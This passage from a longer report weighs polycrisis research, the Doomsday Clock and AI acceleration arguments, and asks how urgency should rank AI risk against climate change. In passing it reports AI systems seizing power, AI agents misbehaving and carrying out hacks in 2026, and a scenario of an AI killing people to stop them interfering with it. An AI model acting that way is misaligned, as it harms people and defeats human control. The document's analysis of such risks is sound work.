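The rise in prices after the COVID-19 pandemic had several connected causes. The pandemic overwhelmed hospitals and disrupted economies, and governments spent heavily in response, which helped trigger inflation. In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine, and the war and the sanctions that followed set off energy and food crises. Poor households then had to spend more of their income on food and less on education or starting a business. This tends to keep them poor, so the next price rise hurts them more. In Lawrence and colleagues' map of these events, inflation is especially exposed to other problems, and the pandemic is especially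 influential. The individual steps are plausible, but the map does not show how much lower prices would have been if the pandemic had not come before the war.

The Cascade Institute, the Canadian research centre behind much of this work, has since applied the model to monitoring. In *Global Systemic Stresses*, Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025) describe 14 stresses acting on nine global systems and suggest indicators that investors can use to follow them. Climate heating alone weakens six of the systems: the climate, ecosystems, health, food, the economy and infrastructure. The spread of AI is another of the 14 stresses, because its capabilities are outpacing its governance. Lawrence and colleagues associate it with harms including lost jobs, cyberattacks, misinformation and arms races.

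They also warn against "trigger fixation". During Canada's record 2023 wildfire season, several leaders blamed lightning and unattended campfires and refused to discuss the long-term changes that had made the fires so destructive. People could make the same mistake with COVID-19. A virus jumped to humans, but it caused a pandemic partly because people had moved closer to wild animals, aircraft carried infected passengers everywhere within days, and many hospitals were in poor condition.

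Researchers can track a stress, but they can seldom predict when or where a trigger will occur. They can therefore warn that the margin for error is shrinking, but they cannot work out from the model how many years are left.

### Does the research support the premises?

Most writing on the polycrisis asserts links between crises without investigating them. In *Characterizing the Global Polycrisis*, Rakowski, Schaan and colleagues (2025) searched for the concept under 41 names. They scanned 2,299 publications and kept 59 for analysis, including ten books from a separate search. Of the works they read in full and rejected, 45 used the idea only as a buzzword.

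Even the 59 remaining publications seldom examined how one crisis affects another. Most described the connections in words, a few mapped them, and only one used a simulation model. Many only listed crises. Climate change appeared in 51 publications, and the other crises ranged from food insecurity to a "crisis of meaning". Only five considered whether a remedy for one crisis might make another worse. AI rarely came up, so this literature is of little use for comparing AI with climate change.

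The evidence for links is therefore good for particular pairs of crises, such as war and food prices, but researchers have hardly tested the whole set. Some links also reduce harm, so an analyst who counts only the harmful ones will overstate the total harm. Rakowski and colleagues note that COVID-19 sharply reduced greenhouse gas emissions for a while, and Lawrence and colleagues accept that one crisis can occasionally dampen another.

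Critics say the concept of a polycrisis is too vague. Lawrence and colleagues agree that the word is of little use if it covers any coincidence of bad events, so they require causal links between the crises. But their definition also requires that the crises "significantly degrade humanity's prospects", and they deliberately don't specify how much harm that means. This makes it hard to say when a polycrisis has begun, or whether a policy has prevented one.

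Critics also suspect political motives behind the word "polycrisis", though they disagree about which ones. Some on the left think it hides the part that capitalist interests play in the world's problems, and associate it with the elites who meet in Davos each January. Yet Rakowski and colleagues found at least 11 publications with arguably anticapitalist, antiglobalist or Marxist views, and none with a clearly libertarian or pro-capitalist outlook. This slant matters because most authors relied on their own interpretation, not systematic analysis, to identify the causes of the polycrisis. Someone who already blames economic growth for most problems will easily conclude that they share a cause. Still, some links are real regardless of politics, such as the war in Ukraine disrupting food supplies, so readers have to check each link separately.

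### What linked risks do to the odds

Suppose, using invented figures, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent from war, 0.5 per cent from a pandemic and 0.2 per cent from harvest failure. If the three are independent, the chance of getting through a year without any of them is 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.998, or about 98.3 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 1.7 per cent. If the risks never change, the expected wait for a catastrophe is about 59 years (1 divided by 0.0169).

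If links between the dangers raise each chance by half, to 1.5, 0.75 and 0.3 per cent, the combined chance rises to about 2.5 per cent a year and the expected wait falls to about 39 years. The chance of at least one catastrophe over the next ten years rises from about 16 to about 23 per cent.

Much of the shortening comes from counting more dangers, whether or not they are linked. The expected wait for war alone is 100 years. The expected wait for the first of all three dangers is 59 years, even if none of them affects the others. People who read a long list of threats and feel that time is short may be reacting partly to the length of the list.

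The 39-year figure is the average time until a catastrophe, not a deadline after which prevention becomes impossible. Because the yearly risk is constant, there is about an even chance that a catastrophe will come within 27 years.

A funder also cannot use the shorter wait to decide which danger to tackle first. Delay is riskier, because a year without protection now carries a 2.5 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 1.7. But the risk from delay has risen by the same proportion for war, pandemics and harvest failures, so their ranking has not changed.

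Links between crises could change their ranking if some links are stronger than others. Suppose that pandemics raise the chances of war and harvest failure by half, while their own chance stays at 0.5 per cent. Preventing pandemics would then remove about 1.1 percentage points of yearly risk: 0.5 from pandemics, 0.5 from war and 0.1 from harvest failure. Preventing war would remove 1.5. If preventing pandemics cost 60 per cent as much as preventing war, a funder who ignored the links would consider it the worse buy, because it would seem to offer only half the benefit. With the links included, it would offer 73 per cent of the benefit and be the better buy. A funder therefore needs to know which crises drive which others, and by how much, but researchers have hardly measured this.

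Some links between crises could even lengthen the expected wait for a catastrophe. Lawrence and colleagues think that global crises are synchronising, so that they strike together or in quick succession. Suppose that pandemics and harvest failures happened only in years of war. At the higher rates, the annual chance of at least one catastrophe would then equal the chance of war, 1.5 per cent, and the expected wait would be about 67 years, longer than with no links. But some wars would come with a pandemic or a famine, which would make it harder for survivors to recover. A funder who looked only at the wait would miss this and think that the world had become safer.

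### When governments respond more slowly

Weaker responses would do more to shorten the time left to act, because on Lenton and colleagues' measure urgency rises with the time people need to respond. If a safeguard has to be in place by 2040 and takes ten years to negotiate and build, governments have to start by 2030. If distrust between them stretches the work to thirteen years, they have to start by 2027, even though the disaster is no closer.

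When the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set the Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in January 2026, its board said that Russia, China, the United States and other major countries had become more aggressive and nationalistic, which undermined the cooperation needed to reduce nuclear, climate, biological and AI risks. The board called the rise of autocracy a "threat accelerant" rather than an existential threat in itself, because it makes the other dangers harder to reverse. Daniel Holz, who chairs the board, added that AI is spreading false information, which also makes every other threat harder to deal with, according to CBS News' *"Doomsday Clock" moves to 85 seconds to midnight*.

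Lawrence and colleagues describe how such a decline could reinforce itself. Economic turmoil helps nationalist leaders gain power, and they cooperate less with other countries, which weakens action on climate change. More extreme weather then drives people to migrate, their arrival strengthens nationalism in the countries that receive them, and the turmoil grows. Lawrence and colleagues stress that this is not inevitable. The chain is also long, and a government could break it at several points, for example by managing migration well.

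But they go too far in claiming that governments cannot resolve entangled crises separately. They count the oil shocks and stagnation of the 1970s as an earlier polycrisis, yet in that decade the United States and the Soviet Union both supported a vaccination campaign that ended smallpox, with the last natural case in 1977. The campaign succeeded while inflation and the Cold War continued. Not every problem requires broad cooperation between rivals, and ending smallpox took only a good vaccine and enough agreement to deliver it.

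### Can one clock measure several dangers?

The Doomsday Clock is the best-known attempt to combine global risks in one figure. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board sets it each year without a formula, after consulting sponsors who include eight Nobel laureates. *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* (Esquire Singapore, 2026) reprints a 2021 interview in which Rachel Bronson, then head of the Bulletin, said that the organisation asks experts to do something "very, very uncomfortable". They have to set aside all nuance and say whether things are getting better or worse, even though a climate scientist, for example, may know very little about the other fields.

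In 2018, Lawrence Krauss, a physicist who then chaired the Bulletin's sponsors, called the Doomsday Clock's setting "frankly arbitrary" in The New Republic's *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?* and said that its direction matters more than its level. He defended the clock as a way to alert people to dangers they seldom think about, and he argued that governments will do nothing if the public is unconcerned.

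Moves of the clock are also hard to compare with one another. Krauss expected the steps to get smaller as the hands approached midnight, because people want some room to remain. The board moved the clock by 30 seconds in 2018 and by four seconds in 2026, but the smaller move does not mean that the world deteriorated less in the preceding year. Joseph Cirincione, a nuclear policy specialist, said in 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight Does Anyone Care* that he feared the clock would lose its power so close to midnight.

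Mediaite's *Stop Taking the ‘Doomsday Clock’ Seriously* points out that the clock stood at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that the board moved it back to twelve minutes in 1963. Both settings are understandable, since the crisis lasted only thirteen days and the nuclear powers had agreed to ban most nuclear tests by the time of the 1963 move. But they show that the clock can be a poor guide to the danger on a particular day.

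A deeper problem is that the dangers unfold at different speeds. Until the late 2000s the clock measured almost only nuclear risk, and midnight was a natural image for a war that could be over in hours. Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear threats?* (2023) argues that the symbol's biggest problem is its extension to other threats, because midnight suggests a sudden end and climate change will not bring one. Krauss eventually came to a similar view. According to The Spectator, he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that it was time to retire the clock because the threats are "different in kind": nuclear weapons, unlike greenhouse gases, could end civilisation in a day.

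When they speak for themselves, the board's members can express more specific views than anyone could infer from the clock's single setting. In September 2026 Holz called AI an "extremely urgent threat" and compared it with the atomic bomb, according to 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026), a Chinese report on an American interview.

### Could AI compress a century of problems into a decade?

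Polycrisis researchers treat AI as one stress among many, but MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give it a much larger role in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in under ten years, and people would then have to deal with many new dangers almost at once.

They reason from the amount of thinking that goes into research. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that the thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast, because developers use more computing power, train models more efficiently and find better ways to use the finished models. This makes little difference while AI's contribution is small, but once it rivals the human contribution, the total rises sharply. For instance, if AI did 1 per cent as much research as people do and its output grew tenfold each year (both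 figures are only illustrative), it would roughly match them after two years and do about ten times as much after three.

The claim does not require AI to improve itself in a runaway loop. According to a summary that accompanied *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse would still expect very rapid progress if computing power soon stopped growing, provided that AI could replace human researchers.

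To show why speed matters, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

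Faster technological change is dangerous because human thought, negotiation and official timetables do not speed up with it. If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through a century of technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also give the example of the American drug regulator, which in 2020 held a key meeting on a COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the vaccine's maker announced its trial results, possibly because the rules require at least 15 days' notice.

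They expect challenges including AI systems that seize power, people who use AI to seize power, new kinds of weapons, and disputes over the rights of digital minds. They accept that well-behaved superintelligent AI could solve some of these, but some challenges will arrive before that help does. Some solutions are also possible only beforehand. For example, the strongest party will presumably have less reason to sign an agreement to share power once it knows that it is the strongest.

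This argument supports a shorter window better than polycrisis theory does, because it identifies a specific cause and specific measures that would expire. But it depends on AI being able to do the work of human researchers across most of science, and the AI companies' own figures for 2026 did not show a tenfold acceleration. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect slower progress where experiments are expensive or slow, as in drug development. A new weapon that needs years of physical testing would therefore arrive later than one a model could largely design by simulation.

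They also do not claim that faster progress would be worse overall, since it would bring new medicines and better tools for cooperation. The argument mainly supports funding work that takes a long time and would be needed early, such as designing institutions. It applies less to problems that people could safely leave until they have better technology.

### Does every generation think its own time is the most dangerous?

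Commentators such as Andreas Kluth have objected that the world has seen overlapping crises before and does not need the new word "polycrisis". In 1970 the Club of Rome, a group of scientists and other public figures, listed 49 connected problems facing humanity. Many of them, including war, poverty and inequality, would fit on a list today. Climate change, the crisis that polycrisis researchers now mention most, did not appear in the group's 1972 report. The group also saw many problems converging, but did not foresee which one would later dominate.

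Current researchers may also be reacting to the news. Rakowski and colleagues found that authors tended to name recent events, such as the financial crash, the pandemic or the invasion of Ukraine, and think that recency bias, or giving too much weight to recent events, may partly explain this pattern.

People who feared nuclear war in 1962 were right about the danger even though the war did not happen, so earlier alarm does not show that present alarm is mistaken. Lawrence and colleagues also give reasons why today differs from the 1970s. Air freight grew sixfold between 1980 and 2020, and the share of people using the internet rose from almost nothing to 60 per cent. World trade in goods grew twelvefold in value between 1980 and 2022. Adjusted for American consumer prices, that increase is closer to three- or fourfold, which is still large. Producers around the world have also come to rely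 on the same crop varieties and computer systems, so one disease or software fault can affect many places at once. People are also pushing the climate and ecosystems out of the conditions in which modern societies developed.

These figures show that the world is more connected, but it is harder to show that it is more dangerous. Connections can also help in a crisis, because ships can carry grain to a country whose harvest has failed and laboratories can share a new virus's genetic sequence within hours. In its 2025 report, the Cascade Institute accepts that dense connections help people learn and innovate, but argues that they become harmful beyond a certain limit. Nobody has shown where that limit is for the world as a whole.

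### Crises as openings for reform

The argument for a shorter window also leaves out the opportunities that crises create. In the ball-and-bowl picture, a system that has left its old state may settle in a better one, and before it settles, a small push can have a large effect. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments regulated the largest financial institutions more heavily. In seventeenth-century Europe, a colder climate ruined harvests and drove mass migrations, but according to a history that Lawrence and colleagues cite, it also helped lay the foundations of modern society.

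The record after COVID-19 is mixed. Bronson saw the pandemic as an opportunity for countries to come together, but thought it ended in finger-pointing. According to the Cascade Institute's report, health systems have returned to roughly where they were before the pandemic, with more exhausted staff and more false beliefs about vaccines. But in May 2025, the members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement after more than three years of talks. The United States had withdrawn from the talks. Governments would probably not have finished such a treaty without the pandemic.

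A crisis can therefore end some opportunities to act and create others. The new opportunities are probably brief, and nobody can predict what will trigger them. A funder who expects more shocks has good reason to pay for draft treaties, vaccine designs and emergency food plans now, so that governments can adopt them in the few months when voters and officials are willing to change policy.

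## How should limited time count when risks are ranked?

A foundation that has listed a dozen good projects against global catastrophes still has to decide which to fund first. The best-known method for ranking problems estimates where an extra dollar will do the most good, but it doesn't account for how long that opportunity will last.

### The standard formula

The method scores problems on importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky first developed it around 2013, for the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, and Owen Cotton-Barratt put it into mathematical form in late 2014. The result is a product of three ratios:

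good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Importance is how much good solving the problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage increase that one more dollar represents, which is larger when the problem has little funding. Multiplying the three cancels the intermediate quantities and leaves the good done per extra dollar.

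A hypothetical disease kills a million people a year. Governments and charities spend $100 million a year on it, and doubling that would prevent 1 per cent of the deaths, or 10,000. An extra $1 million would raise spending by 1 per cent and prevent about 100 deaths. If spending were already $10 billion and doubling it would still prevent 10,000 deaths, the extra $1 million would prevent only one.

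80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two more points mean ten times as much, so that users can add scores instead of multiplying. It also warns that narrow problems tend to rank above broad ones. "Combating malaria" looks better than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. Comparing one carefully chosen AI problem with the whole of climate change gives AI the same kind of advantage.

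### What the formula leaves out

In *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, 80,000 Hours calls the highest-scoring problems "pressing", meaning that an extra year of work on them will have the greatest impact. The term does not mean that time is short. The formula gives the same score whether an opportunity will disappear within a week or still be there in thirty years.

A ranking can account for urgency by letting importance and tractability change over time, as a commenter suggests in the forum discussion *Should we consider urgency as a factor of cause*. A funder can then calculate the formula twice, once for a dollar spent now and once for a dollar spent in five years. Urgency is the share of the value lost between the two dates. If a dollar does 10 units of good today and would do 7 in five years, waiting loses 30 per cent of the value. This works better than adding urgency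 as a fourth factor. Another commenter points out that the units of the existing three factors cancel to give good done per dollar, and a fourth would spoil this unless somebody redefined one of the others.

The second calculation is much harder than the first because it requires forecasting what everyone else will do in the meantime. 80,000 Hours says it has no general way to deal with problems that may receive far more effort in future, and suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are today.

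### When to work early and when to wait

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord describes what makes the value of a dollar or an hour change with time. He begins with a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years making a certain kind of AI safe may find that nobody builds that kind, or that the industry would have solved the problem anyway.

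Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. Correcting a movement's direction early saves more wasted effort than correcting it late. A researcher who gets a degree at 25 can use it for longer than one who gets it at 50. Early work can also multiply. Ord thinks an hour spent recruiting people to a cause could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Finally, some projects consist of stages that people have to complete in order, so extra money at the last minute does not help much. Ord calls this factor serial depth, and it was the one he was least sure about.

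Ord thought that specific research done too early might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. In 2014 the median expert in a survey he cites gave AI an even chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040. He therefore recommended building up people, money and influence first and leaving most of the technical research for later decades.

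Nearsightedness was a real problem in 2014, since the type of neural network behind today's language models did not exist until 2017. But the argument for waiting weakens as a threat gets closer. Researchers can now observe how AI agents misbehave, so technical work has become more valuable relative to recruitment than it was when Ord wrote.

### Soon, sudden and sharp

In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, Ord suggests giving priority to risks that are soon, sudden and sharp. *Should we consider urgency as a factor of cause* quotes his reasons for starting with risks that will strike soon. He argues that people will have time to deal with later risks, that those risks will probably attract more resources as the world gets richer and more worried, and that work on them today is more likely to be misdirected.

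A sudden risk, such as a pandemic, does its damage quickly, so the public and politicians have little time to react once it starts. A sharp risk is unlikely to cause smaller disasters first that could serve as a warning. In both cases, people cannot rely on their usual approach of waiting until something goes wrong and then fixing it.

Ord uses these as rules of thumb for choosing what to work on. The reason for the first is that people can deal with later risks later, as with an asteroid due in 2150. An important exception is harms that come long after their causes, such as the loss of ice sheets. For these harms, "soon" has to refer to the last date when action would still help.

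AI risk looks sudden, but it has turned out to be less sharp than it could have been. The hacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026 were warnings, and a perfectly sharp risk would have come without such warnings. Climate change is neither sudden nor sharp, yet countries have had decades of warnings and still haven't cut emissions enough. Warnings help only if people act on them, so a slow risk can still be urgent.

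### State risks and step risks

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes between state risks and step risks. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines a state risk as one that comes from being in a certain situation, so the total danger grows the longer people stay in it. For example, a planet without asteroid defences is more likely to suffer an impact by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation, and the length of the move does not generally determine its danger. The clearest example may be the arrival of very advanced AI.

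Delaying a safeguard affects state risks and step risks differently. Suppose a state risk carries a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe a year, which adds up to about 9.5 per cent over a century, and a safeguard would halve it. Each year of delay leaves in place 0.05 percentage points of risk that the safeguard would have removed, and there is no deadline. Now suppose a step risk carries a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe at the moment of change, and a safeguard would halve that. The safeguard removes 2.5 percentage points of risk if it is ready the day before the change, but nothing if it is ready the day after. Delay does no harm as long as the safeguard is ready before the change, but with AI nobody knows when the change will come.

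Nuclear war is mostly a state risk. Climate change does not fit either type well. It resembles a state risk because a warmer world faces a higher chance of failed harvests every year it stays warm. But because the warmth lasts, a country that delays cutting its emissions also makes all later years slightly worse.

### How urgency can change the order of work

Because some opportunities expire, it can be best to fund one project first even if another would do more good. A commenter in the same forum discussion gives the example of a student with a quiz on Monday worth 10 per cent of the grade and an exam on Friday worth 20. If the days after the quiz are enough to prepare for the exam, the student should study for the quiz first.

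The same can happen with global risks. In this invented example, a foundation can spend money on reducing risk A or risk B. The figures show how many percentage points each grant takes off the probability of catastrophe.

| Grant | Made now | Made in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.2 | 0 |
| Risk B, first grant | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Risk B, second grant | – | 0.05 |

If the foundation can make only one grant, it should choose B, which removes 0.5 points, compared with 0.2 for A. If it can make one grant now and another in five years, it should fund A first and then B, which removes 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 points. Funding B twice removes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, and funding B and then A removes only 0.5, because by then it is too late to act on A.

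In both cases, each risk is the same size and money spent on B does more good. B may also be by far the larger danger. A comes first only because it can't wait and postponing B does little harm. The foundation loses 0.1 points by postponing B, but it gains 0.15 because its other grant goes to A instead of to a second round on B.

The result is fragile, though. If postponing B reduced its value by 0.2 points instead of 0.1, the total for A and then B would fall to 0.5, and B should come first. Starting with A is also better only if the chance (p) of having money for the second grant in five years is above about 86 per cent, the point at which 0.2 + 0.4p = 0.5 + 0.05p. A charity that lives from one appeal to the next should probably fund B. A government or a foundation with a large endowment can take the expiring opportunity first.

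People who argue about whether AI or climate change is "more important" often confuse the question of which will do more harm with the question of which should get the next grant. Someone can consistently think that climate change will do more harm and that the next grant should go to AI, or the reverse.

### The case that AI is more urgent

Most AI safeguards are useful only if they exist before the systems that need them, and if the transition to those systems is sudden, there may be no time to respond once it has begun. Some of the work also has to be done in order. Researchers have to learn how to test a model for dangerous behaviour before legislators can require the test, and regulators then have to hire people who can carry it out.

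The deadline for having the safeguards ready is very uncertain. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argues that nobody should have either short or long timelines for AI, because experts disagree too much. His median date for AI that doubles the pace of science and could take over the world if misaligned is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from three years to a hundred. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting advanced AI soon, gave a 37 per cent chance that it arrives after the next American presidential term.

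Ord warns that uncertainty about when AI systems will arrive is no excuse for choosing whichever date is convenient. He compares a politician who does this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not. Governments also cannot wait for the uncertainty to clear up, because it will probably last until the systems arrive. He thinks they should prepare for early arrival more than its probability alone would justify, since the world is least ready for it.

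Ord thinks that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting slow projects. These projects can be worthwhile even though AI risk is urgent, because transformative AI could arrive soon or much later. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about four-fifths of its expected value. Someone who thinks that the events since March have raised the chance to one in two would halve the book's value instead, and it might still be better than the alternatives.

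### The case that climate change is more urgent

An advocate of putting climate change first can make the case without guessing when the danger will start. Every year of emissions adds warming that lasts for centuries, so delay will almost certainly do harm, whereas a year's delay in addressing AI risk may turn out to do none.

Nearsightedness is also a much weaker reason to wait on climate change. Engineers know which power stations, vehicles and heating systems emit carbon dioxide and, in most cases, what could replace them. Energy systems have a lot of serial depth, since a country needs new power lines before it can connect the wind farms that will power its electric cars. A coal-fired power station that opens next year may still be running in the 2060s unless somebody pays to close it early.

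Clean technology keeps getting cheaper, so for some purchases, a dollar might prevent more emissions in 2035 than it does now. This is the best argument for waiting. But prices fell largely because governments and companies bought solar panels and batteries while they were still expensive, and prices will fall more slowly if everyone waits.

### Putting the two cases side by side

If urgency means the share of a measure's benefit that is lost by delay, AI and climate change may be closer in urgency than either side expects. On Ord's estimate, an AI safeguard that takes five years to build, and helps only if it is finished before transformative AI arrives, has an 80 per cent chance of being in time. If the one in five chance of AI arriving first is spread evenly over the years, each further year lowers the safeguard's chance by about 4 percentage points, so starting a year late loses about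 5 per cent of its expected value. A climate measure might prevent the same amount of emissions every year from 2027 to 2050, after which the country would have reached net zero anyway. Starting that measure a year late loses one year out of 24, or about 4 per cent of its benefit.

These are rough illustrations, and other assumptions would separate the two. With a year's delay, the AI safeguard would lose about a sixth of its value on Kokotajlo's shorter timelines, but very little if transformative AI is forty years away. A climate measure that prevents a country from building a new coal plant may lose all its value if it comes a year late. The comparison suggests that neither field is more urgent as a whole, and that the choice between an AI project and a climate project depends mostly on how much good each would do and how long the opportunity for each will last.

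### Does neglectedness favour AI?

The usual argument for putting AI first relies on neglectedness as well as on time. Far more money goes to climate change, so an extra dollar for AI safety is a much larger percentage increase. *The Threat of Climate Change Is Exaggerated*, a student's essay that makes this argument, contrasts $579 billion a year for climate change in 2017 and 2018 with around $100 million for making AI safe. Those figures are now old, and they don't support the essay's conclusion that the world spends more than the optimal amount on climate change. The essay bases that conclusion on emissions having risen along with spending, but they might have risen faster without it.

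A ratio of several thousand to one also does not mean that a dollar does several thousand times as much good in the smaller field. 80,000 Hours treats neglectedness as a good sign only if others are ignoring the problem for bad reasons. If they are ignoring it because nobody knows how to make progress, low tractability will cancel much of the advantage. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight, with little justification. Some projects also work better once many people have joined them. For example, the hundredth country to join a treaty may do more than the tenth, because polluters then have nowhere to move. To allow for such cases, MacAskill and two colleagues have proposed replacing neglectedness with a broader factor, which they call leverage.

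For AI, neglectedness is also a reason to act quickly. If returns diminish logarithmically, as 80,000 Hours thinks most likely, doubling the money in a field halves the value of the next dollar. A donor who expects spending on AI safety to double next year will then do twice as much good by giving this year, even without considering when dangerous systems will arrive. Ord says this effect is sometimes larger than the risk of finishing too late.

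By the same reasoning, the argument for prioritizing AI weakens as it attracts more funding. When funding has grown tenfold, the next dollar will do about a tenth as much good, and a ranking from the years when a handful of people worked on AI safety will be out of date. The money AI companies spend on making their own products reliable is harder to count, because only some of it reduces catastrophic risk. 80,000 Hours would usually count only deliberate effort on a problem as spending and account for other helpful spending by lowering the tractability score.

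### When tiny probabilities take over the ranking

Any ranking that multiplies probability by harm runs into a problem with extinction, because so many people might live in the future. If a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, each for a century, there would be ten million billion future lives. A project with a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction would then save 10,000 lives in expectation, and would rank above a vaccination campaign that was certain to save 5,000. A foundation that ranked projects this way would have to abandon vaccines for almost any project that claimed to reduce the risk of extinction.

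Price answers a similar worry by saying that AI researchers give probabilities far from tiny, but this only partly helps. A million-dollar grant changes the probability of an AI catastrophe by a very small amount, and the funder has to multiply that change by all those future lives. Nobody can reliably tell a change of one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion, or rule out that the project makes things slightly worse.

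There is also reason to doubt that the stakes are so vast. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that believing in a high level of existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it, because even if humanity survives one threat, another is more likely to destroy it soon afterwards. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries, and removing a tenth of a percentage point from this century's risk adds, on average, about half a year to that. If the risk is 1 per cent in every century, the same reduction adds about ten years.

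Pessimists about current risk can escape this conclusion if they think the danger will pass. The danger from a step risk such as advanced AI might pass, because humanity has to get through its arrival only once. But then the huge value of preventing an AI catastrophe depends on an optimistic forecast that the world will be very safe for a very long time afterwards. Thorstad doubts that pessimism can support the claim that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important.

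A funder can rank its options twice, once counting all future generations and once counting only people likely to die in the next fifty years. If an AI project comes first both times, the argument about astronomical numbers of future people doesn't affect the decision. If it comes first only in the first ranking, the board should know that its choice depends on counting future generations.

### Whether people alive now should come first

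Many people think they owe more to people already alive than to people who may never exist. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* describes one version of this view, in which extinction is bad mainly because it kills everyone then living, so it is not much worse than a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. Someone who holds this version will reject Parfit's judgement that the last 1 per cent of deaths matters most.

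If priority goes to people alive today, the ranking of AI against climate change depends partly on when dangerous AI arrives. An AI catastrophe in 2035 would mostly kill people who are alive today, while much of the harm from this year's carbon dioxide will fall on people born after 2100. Concern for the living therefore supports work on AI risk if dangerous AI is near, but counts against it if dangerous AI is eighty years away. Heatwaves and floods are already killing people, so spending on flood defences or cooling for poor households ranks well whenever dangerous AI arrives, though it does nothing to cut emissions.

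A very large imagined benefit can dominate a risk calculation even if nobody counts future generations. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of existing people and assumes that they have 40 years left on average, but would have 1,400 if superintelligence abolished ageing. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 years is 42. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years, and would fall to 33 per cent if superintelligence gave people 60 years instead. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the position that Bostrom ends up defending abhorrent.

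The claims of present people are stronger when they are based on duty than when they are based on expected benefit. A government that has promised to help citizens whose homes are flooding should not break that promise because the money is expected to do more good elsewhere. It can reserve a fixed part of its budget for such obligations and rank the remaining options by what they would achieve.

### A ranking or a portfolio?

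Some funders will object that they should not rank risks at all, but spread their money over several. Part of the case for this comes from work on a single risk. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three layers of defence. People can prevent a catastrophe from starting, respond before it becomes global, or be resilient enough that some survive and rebuild. Extinction happens only if all three layers fail, so its probability is

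p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g the chance that it then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe then leads to extinction.

For example, if c is 10 per cent, g is 20 per cent and e is 5 per cent, the chance of extinction is 0.1 per cent. Halving any one of them halves the total, to 0.05 per cent. Taking 5 percentage points off c does this, but taking 5 points off g lowers the total only to 0.075 per cent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that funders should look for the layer whose probability they can halve the most times with their money. Each layer gets harder to improve after the easy work is done, so a large enough budget should be split among all three.

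The best mix of defences also differs between AI and climate change. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI system kills people to stop them from interfering with it. Such a system could anticipate what survivors would do, so shelters and food stores would help less than after a nuclear war. A larger share of AI funding should therefore go to prevention, which has to happen in advance. With climate change, all three layers look useful, because countries can cut emissions, send food when harvests fail, and keep reserves in case many fail at once.

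The argument for three layers does not show how to divide money between AI and climate change, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they leave the division between risks open. But diminishing returns work similarly across risks. In the invented example above, the second grant for B removed only 0.05 points, which is partly why the foundation did better by funding both risks. A funder with a large budget who always gives the next dollar to the project where it does the most good will end up with a portfolio, but still needs the ranking to decide how much each project gets. Dividing the money equally between four dangers also implies a ranking, which is unlikely to be right.

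Small funders have less reason to spread their money. A donor with $50,000 will not exhaust the best opportunity in either field, and can leave diversification to the thousands of other donors. That donor's main question is which useful projects the others have overlooked. If most people working on AI expect a crisis within three years, a small grant to a project that pays off in ten years may add more than another grant to urgent work that many others already support.

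Uncertainty gives large funders another reason to diversify, since a government that bases all its spending on one predicted date for advanced AI will be badly prepared if the date is wrong. It can also look for measures that help against several dangers. *Extinction of the human species* suggests that a civilisation that handles lesser catastrophes well will be better prepared for a threat of extinction. *No Place to Hide*, a study of which places could best withstand a range of global catastrophes, lists food self-sufficiency and good government among the factors that help most often. But it finds that many of the helpful factors conflict with one another. Geographic isolation, for instance, protects an island from a pandemic but makes it harder to import grain after a failed harvest. Even a measure that helps against several risks may therefore leave a country more exposed to another.

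## Where do AI and climate change come out when experts put them on one scale?

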